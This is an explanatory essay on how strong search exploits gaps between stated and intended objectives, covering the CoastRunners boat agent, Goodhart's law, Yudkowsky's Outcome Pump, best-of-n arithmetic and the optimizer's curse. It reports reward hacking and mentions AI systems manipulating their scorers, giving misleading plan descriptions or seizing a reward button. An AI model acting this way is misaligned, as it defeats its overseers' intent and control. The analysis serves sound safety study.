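# Why strong search finds unintended solutions to stated objectives

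## Stated objectives, intended objectives and search

Many computer systems search by generating options, scoring each one, and keeping or reinforcing whatever scores highest. The score usually stands in for something the designers care about but cannot measure directly. A strong search sometimes returns options that score very well but that nobody wanted. Economists know a version of this problem as Goodhart's law, and artificial intelligence researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

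In a well-known example from 2016, the AI company OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Players of the game score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than was possible by running the course normally.

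The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) later explained the case as an example of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal so that the goal is easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward. It is safe when the rewards are "potential-based", which means roughly that the agent earns points for moving up some fixed measure of position and loses the same points for moving back down, so a loop earns nothing overall. Targets that reappear don't meet this condition, because the agent earns points from them again on every lap.

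The game's score is here the *stated objective*, written U: the score, reward, test or instruction that a search runs against. The *intended objective*, V, is what the people who set the task wanted, in this case a fast finish ahead of the other boats. V need not be anything that they could have written down. The *gap*, X, is the difference between the two for a given option, so that U = V + X. For an ordinary good race X is small. For the lagoon loop V is close to nothing and X makes up almost the whole score. (The subtraction assumes that one can express V on the same scale as U, which is an idealisation.)

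A gap between the stated and intended objectives does no harm if it is the same for every option, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. The gap causes harm only when it varies enough between options to put a worse one above a better one. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of the options.

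Notation varies between papers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the same equation as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their "proxy gap" is negative where X is positive. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, at one point uses V for the proxy and U for what is actually wanted.

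The *search space* is the set of all options the process could return. For the boat, it contained every sequence of moves the controls allowed, including the lagoon loop, whether or not anyone at OpenAI had thought of it.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process favours high-scoring options compared with what it would have produced without selection. The simplest process to analyse is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates, scores them all and keeps the top one. For this process, n is an adequate measure of optimisation pressure, but it can't be used to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which changes the program that generates the options and has no n.

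OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to quantify how much selection changes the distribution of outputs. If Q is the distribution before selection and P is the distribution afterwards, the KL divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P/Q) over outputs drawn from P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If selection keeps only the outputs in some subset, the divergence is minus the log of the probability that an output drawn from Q falls in that subset. For example, if selection keeps only the top 1 percent of outputs, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

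Best-of-n costs slightly less, and the exact figure takes a few lines to derive. Rank all possible outputs by score and give each its percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw lands anywhere on that scale with equal probability. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is then the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and for the winning draw the average of log u is −1/n. So:

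KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

That gives about 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.6 nats for n = 100. The second figure is below ln 100, which is about 4.6, because the best of a hundred draws falls outside the top hundredth of the distribution about 37 percent of the time.

The formula is exact only when scores do not tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that in general it is an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely answers, always choosing the better one gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. Extra draws cannot raise the divergence above that, but the formula's value keeps growing.

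Even without ties, the growth is slow. In OpenAI's work on summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Reaching 10 nats by best-of-n would take about 60,000 candidates per answer. Modest selection can still matter a good deal. For WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, keeping the best of 64 answers (about 3.2 nats) beat OpenAI's reinforcement-learning version, though perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

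KL divergence, measured in nats, shows how far a method has moved from its starting distribution, but two methods can move equally far and produce different results. OpenAI found that best-of-n uses a small amount of KL divergence more efficiently than reinforcement learning does. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable measure of how hard a process has searched, but on its own it is a poor predictor of how much harm the search did.

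### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The observation that pressure makes a measure less reliable predates all of these systems. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. This history comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as the British economist Charles Goodhart's own account. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed that an observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The blog post calls this a "humorous, throwaway line". The remark appears in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart,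 1984), a reprint of the conference paper.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law as the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's wording is about a regularity that someone tries to use for control, while Strathern's covers any measure. In economics, the natural explanation for Goodhart's version is that people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Neither wording gives a mechanism or implies that pursuing the measure leaves anyone worse off than ignoring it. A score can become much less accurate among the selected options even when those options are still better than average.

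Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, supplied mechanisms. They define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, and they sort such cases into four variants. Two of the variants need nothing beyond selection:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get players who are less good than their height suggested.
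- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range and stops doing so at extreme values. Wind gauges may read too low in winds above their design limit, so the usual link between measured wind speed and damage fails in the worst storms.

The remaining variants require somebody to act on the system:

- *Causal*: proxy and goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
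- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

The basketball and umbrella examples come from *Embedded Agency*, and the other two come from Manheim and Garrabrant, who stress that the variants often occur together. The boat example seems closest to the extremal variant. In normal races, boats that hit more targets presumably also got further around the course, but this relationship failed once the agent reached scores that no normal race produces.

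According to *Embedded Agency*, regressional effects appear under weak optimisation, followed roughly in order by causal, extremal and adversarial effects as the pressure rises. If that is right, a designer who tests a score under light pressure and finds only a little noise has learned little about how the score will behave under heavy pressure. The paper singles out the extremal variant because the proxy may show no sign of failure until the search is strong enough to leave the familiar range.

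According to the paper, the adversarial variant can apply even to a search with no opponent, because a large and rich enough space is bound to contain some options that themselves carry out adversarial strategies. The space of computer programs, for example, includes programs that manipulate whatever is scoring them.

### Why a larger search space matters

A larger space holds more options whose scores are wrong. This matters because a search returns a top-ranked option rather than a typical one, and wrong scores are concentrated at the top of the ranking, where an option can arrive through either a high intended value V or a high error X.

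Suppose that a score is accurate for all but one option in a million, and that it rates the exception higher than any option could score on its merits. Someone who compares a hundred random options has about one chance in ten thousand of encountering such an exception, and could repeat the exercise many times and still conclude that the score is sound. Someone who uses the same score to compare ten million random options will encounter about ten exceptions, and will certainly pick one if any is present, because they outrank everything else.

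Accuracy on ordinary options therefore puts only a loose limit on error among the top-scoring ones. *Embedded Agency* gives the worst case. If the average error over ordinary options is at most c, and one picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of them, the expected overestimate can be as large as c/f. For the top 1 percent, that is a hundred times c. The actual overestimate may be much smaller, but one can't determine that from c alone.

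Restricting the search space helps for the same reason. If OpenAI's agent could have chosen only among recordings of completed human races, the lagoon loop would not have been an option, though the highest-scoring choice might still have been a slow race with many targets hit.

Wang and colleagues point out that when the scorer is itself a trained model, strong optimisation also moves a system towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where its scores are least reliable. They also describe scoring as lossy compression, because a narrow score gives the same mark to many different behaviours. If a valid proof and a fabricated argument get the same mark, as they may, nothing in the score steers the search towards the proof, and the fabrication may be much easier to produce.

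A larger space also contains more options that are really good, including excellent ones that nobody had thought of, which is why people build strong searches. Whether the highest-scoring option is really good or only scores well by error depends on how large the scoring errors are compared with how much real quality varies.

### Programming errors and misunderstandings

The mistake behind the boat's behavior in CoastRunners was the belief that a high score meant a good race. A programming error, in the usual sense, is code that does something other than what its author specified, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the scoring code was faulty. It awarded points for targets, as its makers had designed it to, and human players had used it without the problem coming up.

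The distinction is not always clear, since a search can also exploit real bugs in the program that scores it. But correcting the faulty line, the usual remedy for a bug, works less well when the stated objective differs from the intended one. Moving the lagoon targets would have removed one bad option and left the rest of the search space unchanged. OpenAI suggested broader remedies, including imitating human players, collecting human feedback, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It also warned that an inferred reward could be wrong in new settings, or could contain unnatural regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal. The inferred reward would then be a new U with its own X.

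Misunderstanding does not explain the boat agent's behaviour either, although OpenAI wrote of specifying goals so that agents cannot misinterpret them. A system that misunderstands its instructions pursues something other than U and would normally score badly on it, but the boat agent scored extremely well. The agent was trained to increase a number and was never told that the race was the point, so it had no instruction to misread. Even if it had understood perfectly what a boat race is for, the same training would still have rewarded circling in the lagoon over finishing, because circling earned more points.

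## The genie thought experiment

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) predates the boat agent by nine years and describes a search that involves no mind. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which changes the odds of future events at its owner's request. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of highly capable AI. People still argue about what the essay proves.

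### The Outcome Pump

The pump contains a tiny time machine. Its owner specifies an outcome, and if that outcome does not happen, the machine resets time and events run again. Someone who connects the pump to a coin, asks for heads and tosses the coin will see heads. The pump breaks no physical laws and only affects which possible future takes place. If the requested outcome is too unlikely, the machine breaks down before producing it.

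Owners can also make graded requests with a "future function", which gives each outcome a probability of triggering a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99 percent of the time and tails 1 percent of the time, the odds are 99 to 1 that a fair coin comes up tails.

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump does not accept English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. He holds up a photograph of his mother, the software picks out her body, and he sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her shattered body away from the centre at great speed.

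The user's stated objective is distance, but he wants his mother alive and well. Distance seemed like a reasonable stand-in because the two go together in the rescues he had in mind. A firefighter who carries her into the street increases the distance and saves her life, while the explosion increases it much more but kills her.

The pump has a safety feature called the Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to futures in which the user presses the button, which should exclude any result that upsets him enough to press it. As he starts to reach for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him. This future avoids the high reset probability because he dies without pressing the button, even though he wanted to.

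Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds. Some share all of the wisher's standards of judgement, so the wisher can safely tell them to do whatever the wisher should wish for. Others, including the pump, are so powerful and so indifferent to those standards that no wish is safe. The rest are not very powerful or intelligent.

### Why each added clause leaves other bad routes open

The obvious repair is to forbid explosions, which the user in the essay does by penalising futures in which the building's materials are spread over too large a volume. His mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then parodies the wish a careful lawyer might write, which asks to get her out of the building, but not by exploding it, making the walls crumble so that it no longer has boundaries, or waiting until the fire is over and a rescue worker carries out her body.

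These clauses fail because each one names an event, while the user objects to what the event leads to. He foresaw that an explosion would kill his mother, so he forbade the explosion. But he didn't give the pump his reason, so it could still kill her in other ways. Yudkowsky compares the growing list to a program that stores "fifteen plus fifteen equals thirty" and thousands of similar facts but has no rule for adding.

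Adding "alive" to the request would help a great deal. But the user also cares whether his mother is badly burned and whether the rescue leaves her traumatised. He would accept the family dog being hit by a car as it ran to alert a fireman, but not the death of a bystander. Yudkowsky grants that all these judgements have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that some program of finite length would reproduce them, but he denies that the program would be short. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

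That conclusion is stronger than the examples support. A rescue in which the dog died or the mother suffered minor burns would fall short of the best outcome, but almost anyone would accept it. One commenter on the essay observed that mistakes tend to matter least for the preferences that are hardest to work out. Someone who wishes for a long life may not know whether he prefers 200 years with a 20 percent risk of a painful death to 201 years with a 21 percent risk, but he knows he doesn't want to become a fungal colony. A wish that only has to avoid disaster could therefore be much shorter than a complete statement of morality. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that nobody can tell in advance which values a strange way of granting the wish will involve, and so which ones are safe to omit.

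He also explains why the original wish sounded safe. A person asked to help would never think of blowing up the building, because people do not consider plans they regard as terrible. The user judges his wish against the plans a human rescuer might consider, but the pump's search space also includes all the plans a rescuer would not.

### The monkey's paw

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had already applied stories about wishes to machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) retold W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses the first of a talisman's three wishes to ask for £200. An official from his son's factory soon arrives to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The second wish brings the son back as a ghost, and the third sends the ghost away. Wiener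 also gave an industrial example, in which a bottle factory is programmed to maximize productivity and unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener called magic "singularly literal-minded" and expected learning machines to resemble it. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory as the rules define it, even if this meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition included that side's survival. Wiener had warned of a different danger, disobedience, in 1949, when he wrote that the genie "will not willingly go back in the bottle" (quoted in Vice).

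Unlike the pump story, Jacobs's story includes someone with a lesson to teach. A holy man enchanted the paw to show the folly of defying fate, so a reader can attribute the son's death to the holy man's intent.

With ordinary tools, people usually get what they want by feedback, comparing intermediate results with what they expected and turning back if something looks wrong. Wiener considered such machines worse because people can't inspect them until they have reached the goal. He thought failsafe devices were useful against a danger that engineers understand but of very little value against one they have not recognised. The user's clause against explosions is limited in the same way, because it covers only a danger the user foresaw.

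### Conditioning and maximising

The pump's effect has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability of a given future without the pump, and r the reset probability that the user assigns to it. On any one run, that future happens and stands with probability p(1 − r). Every reset returns events to the same starting point, so the final probabilities q are in proportion to these products:

q(future) ∝ p(future) × (1 − r(future))

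For a yes-or-no request, r is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds, so the formula reduces to ordinary conditional probability. The pump removes every future in which the condition fails and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged.

Suppose that, without the pump, the mother has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being rescued by firefighters in time, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being thrown clear by an explosion, and no other way of getting far from the building. The most likely future by far is that she stays inside. Once the pump requires "far from the building", only the rescue and the explosion remain. The explosion is still ten times as likely as the rescue, so its probability rises to about 91 percent. Events would run about 900 times on average before the condition held, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is 6.8 nats.

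The same arithmetic shows how much the added clauses help. The table reuses the two figures above and adds two more bad routes, again with invented numbers.

| Way out of the building | Chances in 100,000 without the pump | "Outside" | "Outside, no explosion" | "Outside, no explosion, no fall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion throws her clear | 100 | 50% | excluded | excluded |
| She falls from a window | 50 | 25% | 50% | excluded |
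| The walls collapse around her | 40 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Firefighters bring her out | 10 | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Each clause doubles the chance of a real rescue, but a bad result is still more likely at every stage. Rescue becomes the more likely result only when the remaining bad routes combined are less likely than the rescue.

A maximiser would instead ignore how likely each route is and return whichever possible future puts the mother furthest away. Yudkowsky points out that a nuclear weapon would move her further than a gas explosion, and that a more powerful genie might throw her body out of the Solar System. If one of these outcomes were forbidden, the maximiser would choose the next most extreme one rather than an ordinary rescue, which would only take her as far as the street outside.

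Yudkowsky's graded pump lies between conditioning and maximising. He suggests using it to get as much money as possible from a mysterious machine that spits out cash, with a reset probability of 99.999999 percent if the machine pays $10 and 99.99999 percent if it pays $100. A $100 payment then avoids a reset only ten times as often as a $10 payment. If, without resets, the machine were a thousand times likelier to pay $10 than $100, the pump would still return $10 a hundred times as often as $100.

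The outcome therefore depends heavily on how steeply the function rises. Suppose a rescue that takes the mother 30 metres away is 10,000 times more likely than an explosion that throws her 130 metres. If the chance of escaping a reset is proportional to distance, the explosion's odds relative to the rescue rise by a factor of a little over four, and the rescue remains about 2,300 times more likely. If that chance rises tenfold with every ten metres, the explosion's relative odds rise by a factor of ten billion, making it a million times more likely than the rescue. Yudkowsky says only that the reset probability falls with distance, so the reader cannot tell which of these results the user should have expected.

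Neither conditioning nor maximising requires malice to produce a bad outcome. The essay opens with an elaborate wish from the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to word wishes so tightly that a malicious genie could find no loophole. The pump reaches loopholes without any ill will, because some of the futures that satisfy the request do so by bad routes. Misunderstanding isn't the cause either, since the pump receives no language to interpret and measures the distance correctly.

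### Objections to the pump

Some commenters replied that a pump with a benign prior, meaning favourable values of p, could be safe. Rescuers save people from burning buildings far more often than explosions hurl them out, so a pump that reweights ordinary odds should usually produce a rescue. On this view, only wishes for very unlikely outcomes are dangerous. One commenter proposed a gentler request: no reset if the mother is more than 100 metres away after twenty minutes, and a 99.9 percent chance of a reset otherwise. Then no future can become more than a thousand times likelier than it was. If a rescue had 1 chance in 100 and nothing else could satisfy the request, the pump would raise the chance of rescue to about 91 percent. The chance of a one-in-a-billion freak event could rise to one in a million at most.

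The mathematics largely supports this objection. If a catastrophe has probability c beforehand and the requested condition has probability f, the catastrophe's probability after conditioning is at most c/f. A request that ordinary events often satisfy therefore can't do much harm or much good, and people would most want a pump when f is small. If the rescue had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the gentle setting would raise it to about 9 percent, so the mother would usually still not be rescued.

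Other commenters doubted that the pump's prior would be benign, since it would come from physics and not from anyone's idea of what usually happens in fires. The smallest physical changes that satisfied the request might be a sensor malfunction or a disturbance in somebody's brain. One of them added that this weakens the parable, because the problem would then be a machine that samples from bizarre odds, not the wish. That criticism of the story seems right to me, but it doesn't make the wish any safer, because the safety of "far from the building" still depends on odds that the wording doesn't specify.

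Another reply is that nobody would build such a pump. Engineers design a technology for a purpose and refine it until users can predict its effects, but the pump arrives with none of that work done. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that a powerful enough pump could bring still more powerful pumps into existence. He thought trial and error would not keep up, because what worked on a genie weaker than its user might fail on a stronger one. His answer depends on power growing rapidly, which the original story does not require. Without that assumption, the objection is good wherever mistakes show up early and do little harm, as in the situation Wiener described when he wrote about feedback, but it is weaker where a bad route looks good until the end.

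Another commenter suggested making the genie describe its plan first, so the wisher can correct it. The pump has no plan to describe, but many real searches produce one. Reviewing the plan helps if the reviewer can recognise a bad one. But if the search also favours plans whose descriptions win approval, approval becomes part of the stated objective, and a misleading description can score well even if nobody meant to mislead.

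### Barnett, Yudkowsky and what the essay claims

Several commenters also argued that the essay had aged badly, because large language models trained to follow instructions generally do what their users mean and don't look for perverse readings. Another commenter offered a counterexample from the period of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When asked for a poem that did not rhyme, ChatGPT kept producing rhymes, although it could identify rhyming words and an older model without the same training had no such trouble. This unintended result shows that a system can interpret a request correctly and still not carry it out, though an unwanted rhyme is much less serious than an exploding building.

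*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) examines what MIRI had claimed. It focuses on what Barnett calls value identification, which means producing an explicit function that people can inspect and use, and that rates outcomes about as ordinary people would. This is more demanding than understanding human values, since a system could understand them without making that knowledge available to people. Getting an AI to care about maximising the function is a separate problem.

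Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers used to present value identification as hard, largely because human values are complex, and that GPT-4 showed it was easier than they had suggested. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, in text anyone could read, and usually followed instructions as people intended. He expected that people could ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI thought AIs would fail to understand them. He reads the wishes essay as requiring the judgements an ordinary person would make, so he thinks human-level accuracy meets its standard.

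In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the head of the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he and MIRI had expected machine superintelligences to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the essay's point was the algorithmic complexity of human values, which bears on how much one would have to get a superintelligence to want, not on what it could predict. The example wasn't about an AI, and he said he would have used one if the point had been about what AIs can't do.

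Barnett replied in the comments that he had never attributed the misreading to MIRI. He argued that the complexity of values would matter much less if people had a reliable function for rating outcomes, because "maximise this function" is a short instruction however complicated the function is. Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect function would not reduce the complexity of what has to get inside the AI, and that nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal. The function would also need some physical form. If it consisted of a person pressing a button, an AI might discover that drugging the person or seizing the button worked just as well. Barnett was more hopeful that people could keep control of the scoring, partly because checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one.

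By the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky and Barnett disagreed little about the parable itself. Yudkowsky said the essay illustrates how "crisp physical predicates" fail to capture what people want. Barnett accepted this and said he was disputing the parable's use in a larger argument that alignment is hard.

Yudkowsky is right on the narrow point, since a device that understands nothing can't be evidence that machines fail to understand. But his statement that the example is not about AI needs some qualification. Another commenter pointed out that an essay he wrote in the same year linked to this one from a passage about people who wish to "the genie of an imagined AI".

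Barnett's argument is strongest against the claim that a safe wish must contain an entire morality. The wisher could instead refer to a model that has learned a good approximation of that morality. But Barnett describes value identification as the problem of specifying a function that can be optimised safely, and his evidence is that GPT-4 handles ordinary questions well. What a trained model pursues is a separate matter, and even a model used only as a judge could be right about nearly all rescues but wrong about some very strange ones. Conditioning on the judge's approval would seldom return one of these misjudged cases as long as good rescues were much more common, but a maximiser would choose one if the judge rated it above every good rescue.

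## Choosing the highest score among many candidates

Comparing more candidates does not always give a better result, because a larger search may choose an overrated option that a smaller search might never find.

### An example with three answers

The economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives a small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. A language model can answer a question in three ways, labelled A, B and C here. True quality is the probability that the answer is acceptable. The stated score weights true quality at 60 percent and a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, at 40 percent.

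| Answer | Probability | True quality (V) | Stated score (U) | Gap (X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

C is the worst answer but has the highest score. However, C is rare, and the score ranks the two common answers correctly. Score and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 over the model's ordinary output, so anyone who tested the score on a modest sample would probably be satisfied with it.

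Gans does not apply best-of-n to this example, but the calculation is short. C wins if it turns up at least once in n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. B wins only if every draw is B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. A wins in all other cases. Multiplying each probability by the answer's true quality and collecting terms gives:

expected V = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

For n = 4, 0.98⁴ is 0.922 and 0.49⁴ is 0.058, so the expected quality is 0.4 + 0.461 − 0.017 = 0.844.

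| Draws (n) | A wins | B wins | C wins | Expected stated score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 82% | under 1% | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Quality rises at first because the early draws mostly replace B with A. Little of that gain is left after four draws, when there is only a 6 percent chance that all of them were B. But every further draw still has the same 2 percent chance of being C, and once C appears nothing can outrank it.

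Going from n draws to n + 1 changes expected quality by 0.153 × 0.49ⁿ − 0.01 × 0.98ⁿ. Because 0.98 is twice 0.49, this change is positive only while 2ⁿ is below 15.3, or up to n = 3, so the fourth draw is the last one that helps. With nineteen or more draws, expected quality is lower than for a single unselected answer, and it approaches 0.4 as the number of draws grows. The expected stated score rises with every draw, so somebody who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

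Gans applies pressure differently, through reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. In theory, this multiplies each answer's probability by exp(U/λ) and rescales. A smaller λ weakens the penalty and so increases the pressure. As λ approaches zero, the model always returns C, and quality again falls to 0.4. At larger values of λ, it can do somewhat better than best-of-n, with quality reaching about 0.86 when λ is near 0.035. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so C's narrow lead over A counts as much as a wide one would. The exponential formula depends on the size of the lead, and a lead of 0.02 has little effect until λ is very small.

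Both cases require little optimization pressure. A model that always returns C is only log 50, or 3.9 nats, from its starting distribution.

### Errors that follow a normal distribution

The three answers may give the impression that an imperfect score always turns harmful if one selects hard enough. It doesn't. Suppose that the true value V and the error X are independent, that both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and that the score is their sum. Then the expected true value of an option with score u is:

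E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

The formula follows from ordinary regression. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Because X is independent of V, the covariance of V with V + X is var(V), and the variance of V + X is var(V) + var(X).

If the variances are equal, the slope is one half. This also follows directly from symmetry, because V and X then have the same distribution and each is expected to contribute half of a given total.

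Half of the winner's score is error, regardless of the number of candidates. The table gives the averages when V and X each have a standard deviation of 1, with a perfect score for comparison.

| Candidates | Winner's stated score | Winner's true value | True value if the score had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
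| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner's true value falls short of its score in every row, and the shortfall grows from 1.1 with ten candidates to 3.4 with a million. But the true value also rises with each row. Even choosing by a very inaccurate score does no harm here. If the error had nine times the variance of the true value, nine tenths of the winning score would be error, but the highest-scoring of a hundred candidates would still have a true value about 0.8 standard deviations above average.

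Manheim and Garrabrant use this simple model for the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. They consider the effect unavoidable, since any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among its top scorers, but they note that those top scorers should still be better than average.

In the normal case, expected true value rises linearly with the score, without limit. Among the three answers, it rises from 0.6 at a score of 0.48 to 0.9 at 0.62, then drops to 0.4 at 0.64. Adding candidates to best-of-n can raise the winning score but never lower it, so more candidates can't reduce the winner's average true value as long as expected true value never falls as the score rises. If expected true value does fall near the top of the score range, enough candidates will push the winner into that region.

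A designer also learns more from testing on ordinary options in the normal case, because the relationship between score and true value is a straight line, and whatever holds in the middle holds at the extremes. If the error tended to be large and positive where true value was low, the slope could be negative and selection would do harm, but the harm would start with the second candidate and a small sample would show it. The correlation of 0.88 between score and quality in the three-answer example gives no such assurance, because that relationship bends at a point that ordinary samples rarely reach.

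Errors do not have to be normal, of course, and heavy-tailed errors can behave very differently.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts found the same shortfall in business planning. When a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, that project tends to earn less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average for its own project.

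*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Yakov Ben-Haim, 2019) contains a short proof. In it, the winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best is the option with the highest true value. These may be different options.

1. The winner's estimate minus the winner's true value is at least the winner's estimate minus the best option's true value, because no option has a higher true value than the best.
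2. That in turn is at least the best option's estimate minus the best option's true value, because no option has a higher estimate than the winner.
3. The last quantity averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and the best option is the same one however the estimates turn out.

So the winner's estimate is too high on average, except in special cases where the average error is zero, such as when the estimates always pick out the best option.

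Smith and Winkler measured the effect with simple simulations. If three projects have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors, the project with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The average shortfall is 1.03 with four projects and 1.54 with ten. Identical projects are the worst case, because only the errors determine which estimate is highest.

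The shortfall shrinks as the projects' true values move apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction replaced one set of figures after a reader's query exposed an error in the simulation. With three projects whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected shortfall is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally published, and the project with the highest estimate is the best one 73 percent of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the shortfall is 0.07 and the project with the highest estimate is the best one 98 percent of the time.

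Errors that the options share matter less. Plans for developing an oil field may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good by a similar amount and the ranking hardly changes. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. With independent errors, at least one option looks too good 75 percent of the time, and the company picks that one. With identical errors, the company overestimates its choice only half the time, and the average error is zero.

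In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman says that a naive estimate of the result is too optimistic, but that the optimiser isn't making bad decisions. He and two colleagues reached similar results independently in a 2007 paper on decision trees, in which a person chooses the better of two options at each of many branches and then averages the branches to value the whole tree.

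The tree also shows how a bad forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a company compares a hundred projects under the equal-variance assumptions above. The highest estimated value is 3.5, and the company goes ahead with that project because it costs 3. That was the right project to pick from the hundred, but its expected true value is only about 1.8, which is less than it costs, so the company should have rejected them all.

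A more serious exception is that choosing the highest estimate can be worse than choosing at random when the bad options have much noisier estimates than the good ones. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors. The highest estimate for a good action will be about $12, and there is roughly a 90 percent chance that at least one bad action gets a higher estimate than that. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore gives an average true value of about −$17, compared with −$5 for choosing at random.

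Here, selecting on an unbiased estimate is worse than not selecting at all. The normal case was harmless partly because every option's error had the same spread. When the spread differs, very high estimates come mostly from the options we know least about. If those happen to be bad options, expected true value decreases near the top of the ranking, as it does in the three-answer example.

### Correcting for the curse

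Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine the estimates with a prior, which is the probability distribution the analyst assigns to the options' true values before seeing any estimates. The analyst also specifies a probability distribution for the errors in the estimates. Bayes' rule then gives the expected true value of each option given all the estimates, and the analyst picks the option with the highest expected value.

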